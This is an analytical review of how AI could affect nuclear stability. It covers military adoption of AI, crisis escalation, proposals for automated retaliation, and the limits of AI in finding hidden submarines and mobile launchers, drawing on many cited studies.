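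Horowitz has since applied the idea to AI. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), he argues that AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine than a particular weapon. Perry World House, which he directs, takes the same view of nuclear forces, arguing that how fast militaries absorb AI matters more than how fast it improves. The two should count as one source on this question.

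The US Army's experience with drones shows how an organisation can see a technology work and still fail to absorb it. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), by Jake Steckler, who served as an Army aviation officer, describes what happened. In 2006 a brigade in Iraq began pairing drones with Apache attack helicopters. Its commander said the share of successful missions rose from 80% to as much as 95%, though this is one officer's account and not a controlled comparison. According to Steckler, the Army absorbed little of what the brigade had learned. When it paired Apaches with drones again from 2014, it saw this only as a stopgap for the scout helicopters it was retiring. It chose the Shadow, an ageing drone that took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in some of the wind and rain that Apaches could. Pilots, who already had too much to do, had to manage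 the drone as well. Some units left their Shadows at home when they went to war. The Army still kept the programme going until 2025, and Steckler's own squadron won an award partly for its commitment to it.

A more recent programme, Replicator, promised in 2023 to deliver several thousand autonomous systems within two years, but delivered only hundreds. Steckler blames awkward contracting rules, poor choices of aircraft and weak manufacturing. Replicator also came with no new doctrine for how units should use the systems they received.

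### Invention and diffusion

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding calls it an "innovation fallacy" to judge a country's prospects by what it invents. He argues that a general-purpose technology such as AI shifts the balance of power towards the states that adopt it most widely, which may not include the one that developed it first.

Clark, Patt and Crone of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, give a good historical case in Prussia. By the late nineteenth century, every major and middle-sized power had railways and telegraph lines. Only Prussia built the organisations and infrastructure to exploit them in war, although its rivals could have done so too.

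Clark and colleagues also describe a case that fits Ding's theory less well. The United States developed guided weapons and data networks first, and used them to great effect in the 1991 Gulf War, which is Aschenbrenner's main example of a decisive technological lead. Invention clearly mattered, but the advantage was temporary because other armed forces later acquired similar weapons. A state with a new capability of this kind might therefore gain most by using it early, but nuclear deterrence could make early use against another nuclear power suicidal.

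If diffusion matters most, America's lead in AI models may overstate its advantage. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which ranks the United States 24th in the use of AI, with adoption at 28.3%, compared with 61% in Singapore and 54% in the United Arab Emirates. The piece argues that China is now better than the United States at putting AI to work. These rankings deserve some caution, because high adoption is unlikely to make Singapore a great power, and civilian adoption may be a poor guide to how well an army can use AI.

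Slow adoption could cancel a lead in AI. Suppose country A's best models are four months ahead of country B's, but A's armed forces take 12 months to approve a new model and B's take two. A's soldiers would be using models 12 months behind the frontier, while B's would be using models only six months behind. It is hard to say whether this describes the United States and China, because outsiders know much less about how quickly China's armed forces approve new models than about how quickly America's do.

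### Whether AI could speed up its own adoption

Past adoption rates are based largely on aircraft, missiles and other equipment that needs factories, crews and spare parts. Software can spread much faster. Maven is the Pentagon's AI system for finding and ranking targets. Steckler says its older image-recognition software raised the number of targets it could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000. Adding Claude raised that to 5,000. Maven had been in development since 2017, so the original system took years to establish. Once it was in place, a better model could improve it without the Army having to reinvent how it worked. Future upgrades may be quick for the same reason.

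Agents could shorten the process further, since they can write the code that connects one system to another, draft the paperwork for security approval and run many of the software tests. An agent that operates existing programs may also spare staff from learning new ones. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, already sees signs that the American government may sometimes adopt AI early instead of trailing industry. However, direct evidence that AI speeds up military adoption is still limited, and some delays have little to do with the amount of office work.

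Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the Pentagon ordered its staff in January 2026 to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release. Yet a single security authorisation can take 12 to 18 months, and none of the officials in a mid-2026 survey reported one that took less than six months. The Pentagon also missed its July deadline for showing early results from its main AI projects. Kane and Chaudhry think that cutting back on tests could eventually slow adoption, because soldiers avoid systems they don't trust. In the latest public comparison, from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. Maven may have improved a great deal since then, but no public test shows whether it has.

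War can remove many of these delays. Steckler reports that Ukraine cut its approval time for drones from between one and two years to as little as two weeks. It could do so because the drones were cheap and replaceable. "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it," one soldier told him. An attacker could not simply stop a disarming nuclear strike that went wrong. Militaries will therefore probably adopt software for planning, logistics and conventional targeting faster than one would expect from the historical record, which is a better guide to operations that have to work the first time.

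Slow adoption is also a problem for the defender, which creates some tension within the case for modest gains. Winter-Levy and Lalwani's argument depends on B adapting quickly, but Horowitz's theory suggests that large military organisations seldom do. The two positions are probably compatible because B's task is much easier than A's. B has to disperse its launchers, build decoys and keep more submarines at sea, which armed forces already know how to do, while A has to make thousands of new parts work together. But the Soviet navy's record shows that even the easier task can take a long time, so B's advantage is not guaranteed.

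### What a rival's doubt is worth

A might gain something if B came to doubt its own deterrent, even if A could not disarm B. Karl Mueller, in a chapter in Kreps and colleagues, argues that what leaders believe about AI will matter more for stability than what it can do. Supporters of damage limitation count on this effect. If B thinks A could survive a nuclear war with much less damage, A's threats become more believable, and B may back down in a dispute it might otherwise have contested.

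The doubt could be greatest before the capability exists. Horowitz writes that new technologies often go through "hype periods", when people overestimate how well they work. B might make concessions to A because of a weapon that would have failed. But A's leaders might believe the same claims and take risks that the weapon's actual performance wouldn't justify.

A state that makes a rival doubt its nuclear deterrent can't choose how the rival will respond. China's recent behaviour is the best available example. If Zhang is right that fear for its deterrent drove China's build-up, Beijing responded by building new silos and working on launch on warning, and did not become noticeably more willing to give way. If a poorer rival such as Russia responded in a similar way, the expense might itself be a gain for the United States. But Winter-Levy warns that some of the cheaper responses, such as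 letting junior commanders decide when to launch, make accidents more likely. Horowitz expects that the less a government trusts its second strike, the more likely it is to hand dangerous tasks to AI.

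## The views that AI will make nuclear crises more dangerous or less so

Even if AI left the balance of power unchanged, it might give each nuclear state less time to think in a crisis and more reason to fear the others. It could also make war less likely by warning leaders more reliably and helping them understand their rivals. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz finds a logical case for both outcomes and thinks that psychology and organisational habits will matter more than the technology.

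### Fear of losing a second strike

An early case for greater danger came from three workshops that the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, held in 2017 with specialists in AI and nuclear security. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, report that the participants broadly agreed that AI could undermine stability by 2040 but disagreed about how. "Complacents" thought that finding hidden weapons would be too hard even for advanced AI. "Alarmists" thought that even software that barely worked could frighten a rival into doing something dangerous. "Subversionists" expected states to trick each other's AI, which might reassure a state that was hiding its missiles or embolden one that thought it could fool a warning system.

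The alarmists' argument holds even if the threat isn't real. In the earlier example, about 46 of state B's 50 mobile launchers would survive if state A could locate a tenth of them, but only 14 would if it could locate nine-tenths. Even if A can locate only a tenth, B's planners can't rule out the worse case. If they want 20 launchers to survive in that case, B needs 72. A, which knows how poor its software is, sees B's force grow by 44% for no obvious reason and may start building too. If B can't afford the extra launchers, it may instead adopt launch on warning, and a false alarm could then start a war.

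Geist and Lohn think something like this happened in Russia. At the start of this century, Russia planned to rely on mobile missiles and scrap the large silo-based ones it had inherited from the Soviet Union. Its leaders then began to doubt that the mobile missiles could survive American efforts to find them, and invested in Sarmat, a large missile in a fixed silo. Because a silo is unlikely to survive an attack, Russia would probably have to fire Sarmat while American warheads were still on their way. The example is only suggestive, because Russia also feared missile defences, and a large missile is useful against them.

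The pressure on B could be greater if A threatened B's launchers with conventional weapons, because such a threat is more credible than a nuclear one. B might fire its missiles before it lost them, or retaliate after an attack that had only partly worked. Geist and Lohn suggest that a tracking system that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that works. The workshop participants expected the riskiest period to come just after AI made something new possible, when mistakes and misunderstandings are most likely.

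### Faster wars and shared networks

AI could speed up the conventional war that comes before a nuclear one. If one state uses AI to choose targets and coordinate attacks, its opponent might lose in days a campaign that would once have taken months. The opponent's leaders might then worry about losing their commanders and communications before they had properly considered whether to use nuclear weapons. They could respond by adopting launch on warning, or by authorising junior commanders in advance to fire. Both measures leave fewer chances to catch a mistake. Horowitz adds that people in a hurry tend to rely on intuition instead of reasoning.

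He also gives the main objection, that nuclear powers have always planned for conventional wars going badly and so have already allowed for decisions under pressure. This is reassuring only if the plans still suit the speed of the war. A procedure that gives leaders two days to consult may be useless if the front collapses in one day.

Nuclear and conventional forces often share satellites, radars and communications, a problem known as entanglement. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, imagines a state, A, giving an AI system authority to attack satellites that track targets for the conventional weapons of its rival, B. If some of those satellites also support B's nuclear forces, B's officers would see only that part of their nuclear network had stopped working, which is also how a disarming strike might begin. A human officer could choose the same targets, but AI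 makes the mistake more dangerous if it attacks many satellites before anyone on A's side has asked what else they do. A promise to keep AI away from nuclear launch decisions wouldn't prevent this, because A has put no AI into its nuclear command, control and communications.

Kimball, writing in September 2026, also worries that commanders under pressure might receive an algorithm-generated menu of responses that leaves out more creative solutions, and that automation bias would make them less likely to look for any. He warns that autonomous weapons could attack nuclear-related sites and provoke nuclear retaliation. He writes that India made such an attack in its 2025 war with Pakistan, but doesn't explain what part AI played in it. Since that war ended without nuclear use, it is better evidence that a conventional war can reach such sites than that nuclear retaliation will follow.

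Kimball says the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to put AI into nuclear command as well as conventional forces. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, describe the Pentagon as less hurried, giving nuclear uses lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work. If so, faster conventional war and attacks on shared networks are probably the more immediate dangers, because they can arise from the uses that the Pentagon is adopting first. Shanahan (2025), a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, warns of another danger in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, which is that AI in conventional systems could shape the intelligence that reaches nuclear decision-makers without their knowing it.

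### Better warning and better forecasts

The simplest argument that AI could make crises safer is that it could give leaders more time to decide. Suppose a missile fired from a submarine takes 15 minutes to arrive. If officers need five minutes to confirm the attack and four to send orders, the president has six minutes to decide. If AI cuts confirmation time to two minutes, the president has nine. Horowitz thinks the extra time could allow more careful thought and reduce the pressure to respond to a false warning. This depends on the AI being right. In 1979, a training tape caused an American false alarm, and Lin points out that software that saw only sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the tape for a real attack.

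AI could also help leaders avoid mistakes long before anyone fires a missile. *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) gives the example of the Soviet cargo ship *Aleksandrovsk*. In 1962, US intelligence photographed it loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and later unloading in Cuba just before the missile crisis. Analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963. In the meantime, American military leaders were planning to bomb and invade Cuba. Software that made the connection in time might have made an invasion look far more dangerous, though it might also have persuaded some officials to attack sooner.

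Geist and Lohn describe how better intelligence could reduce the danger over the longer term. If no state could prepare an attack in secret, America's allies would need less reassurance, so the United States could manage with fewer nuclear weapons and its rivals would have less to fear. They acknowledge that this would take a good deal of luck. All sides would need equally good intelligence, peaceful intentions, and systems that deserve their officials' confidence. Equally good intelligence seems a long way off, because the United States has about five times China's computing capacity in AI clusters.

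The Heritage Foundation, a conservative US think tank, has published a more specific proposal. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, wants the Pentagon to use AI to estimate how a rival would react to American military options. He imagines planners considering a conventional attack on a Chinese naval base on Hainan island. A model of China's leaders, their aims, their forces and what they have at stake might then produce this forecast:

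| Chinese response | Probability |
|---|---|
| Large conventional attacks on US bases in Guam and Japan | 68% |
| No response | 20% |
| Nuclear attack on the US base in Guam | 10% |
| Nuclear attack on Hawaii | 2% |

If an AI model forecast a 12% chance of nuclear retaliation, planners might choose a less provocative target. Peters would also have commanders use such a model after a Chinese nuclear attack, to find the response most likely to end the war. He would treat the forecast as one input among several and would never let AI choose the course of action. His strongest point is that "it's irresponsible not to use" AI models if they can predict an enemy's reactions better than people can, since planners have to guess at those reactions anyway.

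Nobody knows whether AI can predict these reactions better than people can. Telling a true risk of 12% from one of 25% with reasonable confidence would take around 50 comparable crises, and there has never been a nuclear exchange. Human advisers lack this experience too, as Geist and Lohn note, but a general's hunch is easier to recognize as a guess than a figure such as 12%, which sounds like a measurement. A forecast could also make leaders bolder, for example if a president focuses on the 88% chance of avoiding nuclear retaliation rather than the 12% chance of suffering it. Geist and Lohn warn that a state that trusts its ability to predict escalation may take risks it would otherwise have avoided.

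### Whether faster progress would reduce uncertainty

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter of Kreps and colleagues that developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) faster could make the world safer. She defines AGI as a system that can reason, learn and plan on its own across many fields. She thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when states know that something important is coming but can't judge how far their rivals have got. She compares this to 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between Washington and Moscow led to repeated crises. Once AGI exists, she thinks, rival governments could use it to simulate how each would interpret a blockade or a troop movement. They could keep their own systems but agree on common methods for testing them, so that their forecasts of a crisis would be more alike.

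Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in the same volume that racing is itself the danger, because companies and countries that hurry will cut corners on safety. A calculation with invented figures shows where he and Kreps differ. If the risk of a catastrophic crisis is r each year, the risk over T years is 1 − (1 − r)ᵀ. At 2% a year, the risk is 33% over 20 years and 10% over five, which favours Kreps. But if hurrying raises the annual risk to 8%, the risk over five years is 34%, so the shorter wait does not reduce the total risk. The calculation leaves out any risks from AGI once it exists.

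Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage expected computers to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If Brundage is closer to the truth, the uncertain period will be short anyway, so shortening it would help much less.

Her argument also depends on openness at least as much as on speed. She assumes governments can see enough of each other's test results and computing use to follow each other's progress, but concedes that a state that reveals its progress could lose out to one that doesn't. Governments have so far shown little openness about nuclear uses of AI. In a 2025 commentary published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Mennesson and Harjani pointed out that recent American and Chinese AI policies did not mention NC3, and asked whether this was deliberate.

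### The case for an American dead hand

The most controversial proposal for making nuclear war less likely is an American system that could retaliate automatically. Lowther and McGiffin (2019) propose it in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* because attacks now take less time to arrive, which they call attack-time compression. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes and a submarine's missile about 15, while a hypersonic cruise missile might take only six. Lowther and McGiffin worry that a rival might come to believe it could destroy America's leaders or their communications before they could order a response.

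They considered three other remedies. The United States could make its forces better able to survive a first strike, strike first when intelligence showed an enemy was about to attack, or station missiles near its rivals so that they would have equally little time to respond and would want a treaty. They thought all three had serious drawbacks and added a fourth, an AI-based system with responses decided in advance.

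In *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, Lowther and McGiffin (2024) describe an automated system for nuclear retaliation. In peacetime, a new president would go through a range of possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would detect an attack and show the president the chosen response that best fit it. In automatic mode, it would carry out that response itself. During a crisis, the president could switch the system to automatic and tell the enemy, who would then know that killing the president wouldn't prevent retaliation. Unlike the Soviet Perimeter system, it would match its response to the attack. Lowther and McGiffin oppose giving control to a general AI and regard the decision as the president's own, made calmly in advance.

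As a safeguard, several algorithms of different designs would have to agree before an assessment went further, and a person would step in if they disagreed. If three algorithms each mistook harmless data for an attack one time in 1,000, and their errors were independent, all three would be wrong together only one time in a billion. But their errors wouldn't be independent if they all received the same false data. In the worst case, all three would fail together one time in 1,000, and the extra algorithms would add no protection.

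O'Brien replies to the 2019 article that the new weapons shorten warning less than Lowther and McGiffin suppose. Russia's Avangard, which glides to its target, is slower over a long route than an ordinary ballistic missile. Its Poseidon nuclear torpedo could reach a port but not the headquarters of America's nuclear forces in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines could threaten Washington, but they could during the Cold War too. O'Brien also expects an enemy to feed false data to American sensors before a war and attack the sensors once it begins, when an automated system would need them most. He prefers mobile command posts, backup communications and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Depp and Scharre, 2024) likewise recommends a stronger second strike and a firm American promise never to build a dead hand.

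O'Brien, Depp and Scharre have the better argument. Retaliation doesn't have to come within minutes to deter an attack, so long as enough submarines survive and someone can give the order. Switching to automatic mode could also make a crisis worse, since a rival might take it as a sign that the United States was about to attack. Lowther and McGiffin are more convincing when they complain that presidents don't take part in nuclear exercises and might have less than ten minutes to make a decision they had never practised. But a president could practise without letting software control the launch. The case for automation would be stronger if submarines were no longer safe at sea, because the United States could then lose the force that lets it wait before retaliating.

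### Judging AI use by use

Many of these writers think AI could both help and harm stability. Peters and Kimball, who stress opposite effects, both want people to decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Depp and Scharre think AI could improve early warning and make second-strike forces harder to destroy, but they oppose putting nuclear weapons on drones that can go out on patrol and return. They point out that in 2017 the US Army lost contact with a small drone in southern Arizona, and the drone flew more than 600 miles to Denver. Horowitz is less sure that nuclear-armed drones are a bad idea. He writes that drones that stayed at sea or in the air for months could make retaliation more certain for a country with few nuclear weapons.

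The table sets out what these authors say about the main uses.

| Use of AI | Case that it stabilises | Case that it destabilises |
|---|---|---|
| Missile warning | Gives leaders more time and makes surprise attacks harder (Depp and Scharre, Horowitz) | May give leaders false confidence in a mistaken warning (Lin) |
| Tracking launchers and submarines | Better intelligence could reassure both sides if they had it equally (Geist and Lohn) | Weakens confidence in a second strike (Shanahan) |
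| Forecasting a rival's reactions | Helps leaders avoid provoking a nuclear response (Peters) | May encourage risk-taking (Geist and Lohn) |
| Automated retaliation | Makes retaliation more certain (Lowther and McGiffin) | Could turn an error into a war (Depp and Scharre) |
| Nuclear weapons on returning drones | Could help small forces survive (Horowitz) | Operators may lose control of them (Depp and Scharre) |
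| Autonomous attacks on satellites | None of these authors makes one | May look like an attack on nuclear forces (Lin) |
| Checking compliance with treaties | Makes cheating easier to detect (Shanahan) | None of these authors makes one |
| Maintenance and control of access to weapons | Keeps weapons reliable and out of the wrong hands (Lin) | Mistakes in maintenance usually matter little, but access is more sensitive |

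Shanahan concludes that the dangers of much faster decisions or less human involvement probably outweigh the benefits. Lin offers criteria for judging uses that nobody has thought of yet. AI is less risky when mistakes do little harm, people have time to check its output and there is a clear right answer to compare it with. It is also less risky if companies already use something similar, the rest of the system can work without the AI, and the damage can be limited when it fails. Predicting when a missile part will wear out meets most of these conditions, but judging whether an enemy intends to attack meets few of them. This counts against Peters's proposal, although his commanders would also have other advice.

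Lin adds that the danger depends on the weapons as well as the software. A false warning is most dangerous to a country with missiles in silos. If the country relied on submarines instead, its leaders could safely wait even if the software made the same mistake.

### Evidence that could change minds

Horowitz says there isn't yet enough evidence to settle the dispute, because the use of modern AI in nuclear forces is too new. He suggests both sides may be right at different times. He expects the danger to be greatest during the early hype. After some failures, people may trust the technology too little, even though it has improved. Union generals in the American Civil War, for example, preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to faster breech-loaders that already worked well. An officer who had stopped trusting AI might likewise ignore software that had correctly identified a false alarm.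 People's expectations match the technology's performance only after they gain experience with it.

People who expect greater danger would have less reason to worry if governments responded to better surveillance by hiding their forces more effectively and avoided launch on warning. Exercises could also reassure them, if officers who used AI took longer over their decisions and caught errors that the organisers had planted. China's work on launch on warning supports their view, but the fears that Zhang describes are about American weapons and missile defences in general. The evidence would be stronger if Chinese planners had cited AI as a reason for this work.

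The view that AI will make nuclear crises safer would be weaker if warning software failed on records of past false alarms it had never seen, or if AI predicted governments' behavior in conventional crises no better than experienced analysts do. Conventional crises happen often enough to make that comparison, but a model that predicted them well might still fail to predict a nuclear decision. Kreps's argument would be stronger if American and Chinese estimates of each other's AI became more accurate as the technology advanced. DeepSeek surprised Washington even after years of rapid progress, which is evidence against her argument.

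## Whether AI can expose hidden nuclear forces

Any plan for a disarming strike needs sensors and software that can find submarines and mobile launchers. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, argue that a combination of new technologies could allow continuous tracking of both. Two more recent studies are much more sceptical, but they deal only with submarines. Finding submarines is a very different problem from finding launchers on land, because radar can pick out a lorry on a road directly, but neither radar nor light travels far through seawater.

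### How passive sonar works

A nuclear-powered submarine's machinery and propeller constantly make some noise. Sound carries a long way underwater, so navies listen for submarines with passive sonar, arrays of underwater microphones on the seabed or towed behind ships and other submarines. Unlike active sonar, which sends out pulses of sound and listens for echoes, passive sonar does not reveal its user's position to others nearby.

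Whether an array detects a submarine depends on the sonar equation:

SE = SL − TL − NL + AG − DT

Signal excess equals source level minus transmission loss, minus noise level, plus array gain, minus detection threshold. The source level is how loud the submarine is, transmission loss is how much its sound fades on the way to the array, and the noise level is the background noise there. Array gain is the benefit of listening in one direction and shutting out noise from the others. The detection threshold is how far the signal must stand out from the remaining noise to report a submarine without too many false alarms. If the signal excess is above zero, detection is likely.

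All these quantities are in decibels, a logarithmic unit. An increase of 3 decibels roughly doubles the intensity of a sound, 6 decibels quadruples it and 10 decibels multiplies it by ten.

AI mainly helps to find submarines by lowering the detection threshold, because software trained on sound recordings may recognise them from a fainter signal. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Advanced Undersea Systems and Technology* describes machine learning that already tells cargo ships, tankers and tugs apart by their sound.

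A modest improvement in software could reduce the number of sensors needed to search an ocean for submarines. Suppose, for illustration, that an array can detect a certain submarine 5 km away, and better software provides a processing gain of 6 decibels, enough to detect a signal a quarter as strong. If the sound spreads equally in all directions (spherical spreading), its intensity falls with the square of the distance, so the detection range doubles to 10 km. Each sensor then covers about 314 square km instead of 79. Covering 5 million square km of ocean would take about 16,000 sensors instead of 64,000, before allowing for any overlap.

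But 6 decibels is small compared with the natural variation in the sea's background noise. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, reports that this noise varies by a factor of 100, or 20 decibels, between winter and summer in the deep South China Sea. In the Barents Sea, where Russian submarines patrol, shipping has recently been adding about 10 decibels a decade, which would more than cancel the gain in the example. Submarines are also getting quieter. A Chinese study that Stefanick cites estimated that an American seabed array near Japan's Miyako Strait could detect a slow Chinese submarine at ranges from 5 to 63 km. For an array towed behind a ship, the range was only 1 to 6 km.

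False alarms set another limit. If each of 16,000 sensors checks for submarine sounds once a minute, the network makes about 23 million checks a day. Even if only one check in 100,000 gives a false alarm, that is about 230 false alarms a day, when there may be only ten real submarines. Software then has to link the reports into tracks, and false reports produce false tracks. According to Stefanick, tracking software can fail even with unlimited computing power once false alarms are dense enough. AI can therefore help a lot by rejecting false alarms, but more computing can't make up for a signal that is too weak.

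### What a gradual improvement is worth

In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (*International Security*, 2026), Sanchez asks whether new technology could leave missile submarines vulnerable to a disarming strike. He assesses the four main groups of technology in the debate: quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics. He finds that only AI applied to passive sonar can improve detection, an advance he calls "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". He thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades.

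His reassurance applies to submarines that are hard to find today, and China's may not be among them. Erickson (2026) writes in *Statement for the Record* that China's planned Type 096 will be its first truly survivable missile submarine, which implies that its current ones are not. Gradual improvements in sonar could therefore matter more to China than to the United States.

Stefanick's search model gives some idea of how much. He imagines ten American attack submarines, which hunt other vessels, looking for five Russian or Chinese missile submarines in 3 million square km of sea. He makes the hunters' job unrealistically easy. They always detect a target within 10 km, never raise a false alarm, know which fifth of the area each target is in, and meet no opposition. They would still need 63 days to sweep the whole area once. A moving target may also slip into water that they have already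 searched, so the chance of finding it within t days is

P = 1 − e^(−t/63)

After 60 days the hunters have about a 10% chance of having found all five. After 180 days, it is 77%.

If AI doubled the detection range to 20 km, the sweep would take half as long, and by the same formula the chance of finding all five within 60 days would rise to about 45%. That would be a considerable gain in a long conventional war, even though the improvement in sonar is only evolutionary. It would do little for a surprise attack, because the attacker can't spend 60 days searching.

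The hunters must also keep tracking each submarine after finding it, because a disarming strike requires knowing where all five are at once. The US Navy could do this in the Cold War. A former commander of its Pacific Fleet recalled that it could "do a body count" of Soviet missile submarines, in port or at sea. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such an advantage over Russia or China. Nuclear submarines are now so hard to hear that they occasionally collide, as a British and a French one did in the Atlantic in 2009.

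Russia and China also keep their missile submarines close to home, in waters they can defend with aircraft, mines and seabed sensors. Stefanick expects AI to help the defender more than the intruder there. A fixed sensor records the same stretch of water for years, which provides far more data for machine learning than a visiting submarine can collect. The defender can also use decoys. One Russian design bureau advertises an underwater drone that imitates a submarine and has a range of 1,400 km, but playing an amplified recording of a real submarine might be enough to fool an intruder.

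### Satellites and underwater drones

The rival case depends mostly on methods that Sanchez rejects, including the satellites and underwater drones that Pimpale proposes. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a new radar constellation in 2028. Stefanick cites a Chinese simulation in which radar was much less likely to detect a submarine's wake if the wind was strong or the submarine was slow or deep, and a missile submarine on patrol has strong reasons to be both.

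According to Pimpale, a laser can detect the submarine itself at depths of up to about 200 metres. Stefanick estimates that a satellite would have to fire about 2,000 pulses a second to hit a ten-metre-wide hull three times in one pass. That requires a powerful laser, but clouds are a bigger problem because they block the beam and cover between 50% and nearly 80% of the Taiwan Strait, depending on the season. Decoys would also be cheap, since any other object ten metres across would look like a submarine.

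Magnetic sensors can detect, from about 1 km away, the distortion that a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field. Some people claim that quantum versions could reach 6 km. Because the distortion weakens with the cube of distance, that would take a sensor 216 times as sensitive, which would also respond to much smaller decoys.

Underwater drones would have to follow the submarines. *Unmanned Underwater Vehicle (UUV) Systems for Submarine Detection*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that they could transform the hunt for submarines because, unlike fixed sensors, they can move with the target. Stefanick replies that no drone has the endurance to follow a nuclear submarine for a whole patrol, so each would have to hand over to another. If drones can signal to each other over 10 km, one would have to be waiting at every point of a 10 km grid. By Stefanick's calculation,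 covering 10 million square km of open ocean would take 100,000 drones, plus many more in transit or under repair.

Stefanick's better objection to pursuing submarines with drones is that a signal loud enough to carry 10 km underwater is probably loud enough for the submarine to hear, which would alert its captain. This objection would hold even if AI made military hardware ten times cheaper, as Pimpale forecasts, which might make 100,000 drones affordable.

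The remaining argument that AI could expose hidden forces relies on combining sensors, which Fetter and Sankaran stress. Two unrelated sensors would rarely raise a false alarm about the same place, so each could report much weaker signals, and AI is well suited to comparing them. But both sensors have to observe the same patch of sea at nearly the same time. To get the most from weak signals, they would also have to share their raw data, and moving large amounts of data from underwater is hard.

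### China's undersea network

China is trying to build such a system. Horowitz (2026), in *China's Undersea Strategy*, testimony to a commission of the US Congress, describes the five layers of its "Transparent Ocean" programme:

- seabed observatories and listening arrays, connected by cable
- buoys that relay data by satellite, mobile network or sound
- ships and aircraft
- satellites that observe the ocean
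- an AI system to combine all the data, which Chinese military writers call the "Deep Blue Brain"

China is testing two designs of underwater drone about 40 metres long, with a claimed range of 18,500 km. The largest American equivalent is 26 metres long and has a range of 12,000 km. Chinese researchers have tested a quantum magnetic sensor carried by a drone, but tracking submarines with it would require a huge network of sensors.

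Horowitz says the sensor network is still in research and prototyping. He thinks AI is unlikely to make the ocean transparent, because underwater communication is so difficult, but he doesn't rule out a breakthrough. He worries most about American attack submarines near Taiwan and elsewhere inside the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. Erickson agrees that China is getting better at finding submarines inside the chain and that its ability remains far more limited beyond it.

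American missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific without going near the First Island Chain. For now, the programme is more likely to protect China's missile submarines from American anti-submarine forces than to expose American ones. That would strengthen China's second strike without weakening America's.

### Tracking mobile launchers

AI has more data to analyze on land. China and Russia have mobile nuclear missile launchers, and the United States has none. Radar satellites can detect these vehicles at night and through cloud, but a satellite in low orbit passes over any one place for only a few minutes. A launcher can drive away during the revisit time, which is the gap before the next satellite arrives.

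Suppose a launcher can travel in any direction at speed v, and a warhead destroys it by landing within a distance r. If the attacker last saw the launcher a time t before impact, it takes roughly (vt/r)² warheads to cover everywhere the launcher could have gone. The table assumes a speed of 40 km per hour and a lethal radius of 4 km.

| Time between last sighting and impact | Distance the launcher could cover | Warheads needed |
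|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 7 km | 3 |
| 30 minutes | 20 km | 25 |
| 1 hour | 40 km | 100 |
| 2 hours | 80 km | 400 |

Real launchers need roads or firm ground, so the true numbers would be lower. But a launcher can keep moving during the missile's flight, so the flight time has to be added to the age of the image. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. Unless it could change its aim on the way, even an attacker who saw the launcher at the moment the attacker fired would need 25 warheads per launcher, or 1,250 against 50 dispersed launchers. A very large arsenal can therefore partly make up for poor tracking. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, doubted that a planned American radar system could follow China's DF-31 launchers continuously, but still concluded that their survival was not guaranteed, because the United States had so many weapons.

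AI can shorten the delay between taking a satellite image and acting on it. Asia Times notes in a 2026 article on Chinese satellites that an image a few hours old may be useless against a mobile launcher. Onboard software could detect movement without waiting for analysts on the ground, though other sensors would still have to confirm the detection. Software cannot shorten an attacking missile's flight time, so an attacker would also want missiles based close to the target.

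Pattern recognition can also produce many false alarms. If a region held 100 launchers and 100,000 lorries of similar size, software that recognised 99% of the launchers and mistook only 1% of the lorries for launchers would flag 99 launchers and 1,000 lorries, so only about one alert in eleven would be real. A second sensor would help a great deal. An essay in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that combining radar with optical images makes hiding much harder, because camouflage then has to defeat both. Software could also follow vehicles from their known garrisons, which would rule out most of the lorries.

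The most thorough test of the radar part of this argument is *Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He designed several satellite constellations, simulated how often each would detect a launcher, and then planned model attacks that allowed for the remaining uncertainty. He found that tracking would take 50 or more satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars, and that the defender could defeat the system with cheap countermeasures or ones it already had.

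A launcher in a tunnel is invisible to radar, and if the tunnel has several exits, the attacker has to watch them all. Satellites follow predictable orbits, so crews can move in the gaps between passes. If 50 launchers travel with 200 convincing decoys, the attacker has five times as many targets. Jamming can hide vehicles or add false ones to the radar image, though Stefanick notes that convincing deception requires knowing the radar satellite's position precisely. As more satellites go up, the gaps between passes will shrink until crews can no longer use them to move, but tunnels and decoys will be as useful as before.

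The defender could also attack the satellites. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* reports that Russia has put probable prototypes of anti-satellite weapons into low orbit five times since 2017, the last four in orbits matching those of American national security satellites. If each tracking satellite costs billions of dollars, losing ten would be a disaster for the attacker. Hundreds of cheap satellites would be much harder to disable, so AI would help the attacker most here by cutting the cost of building them.

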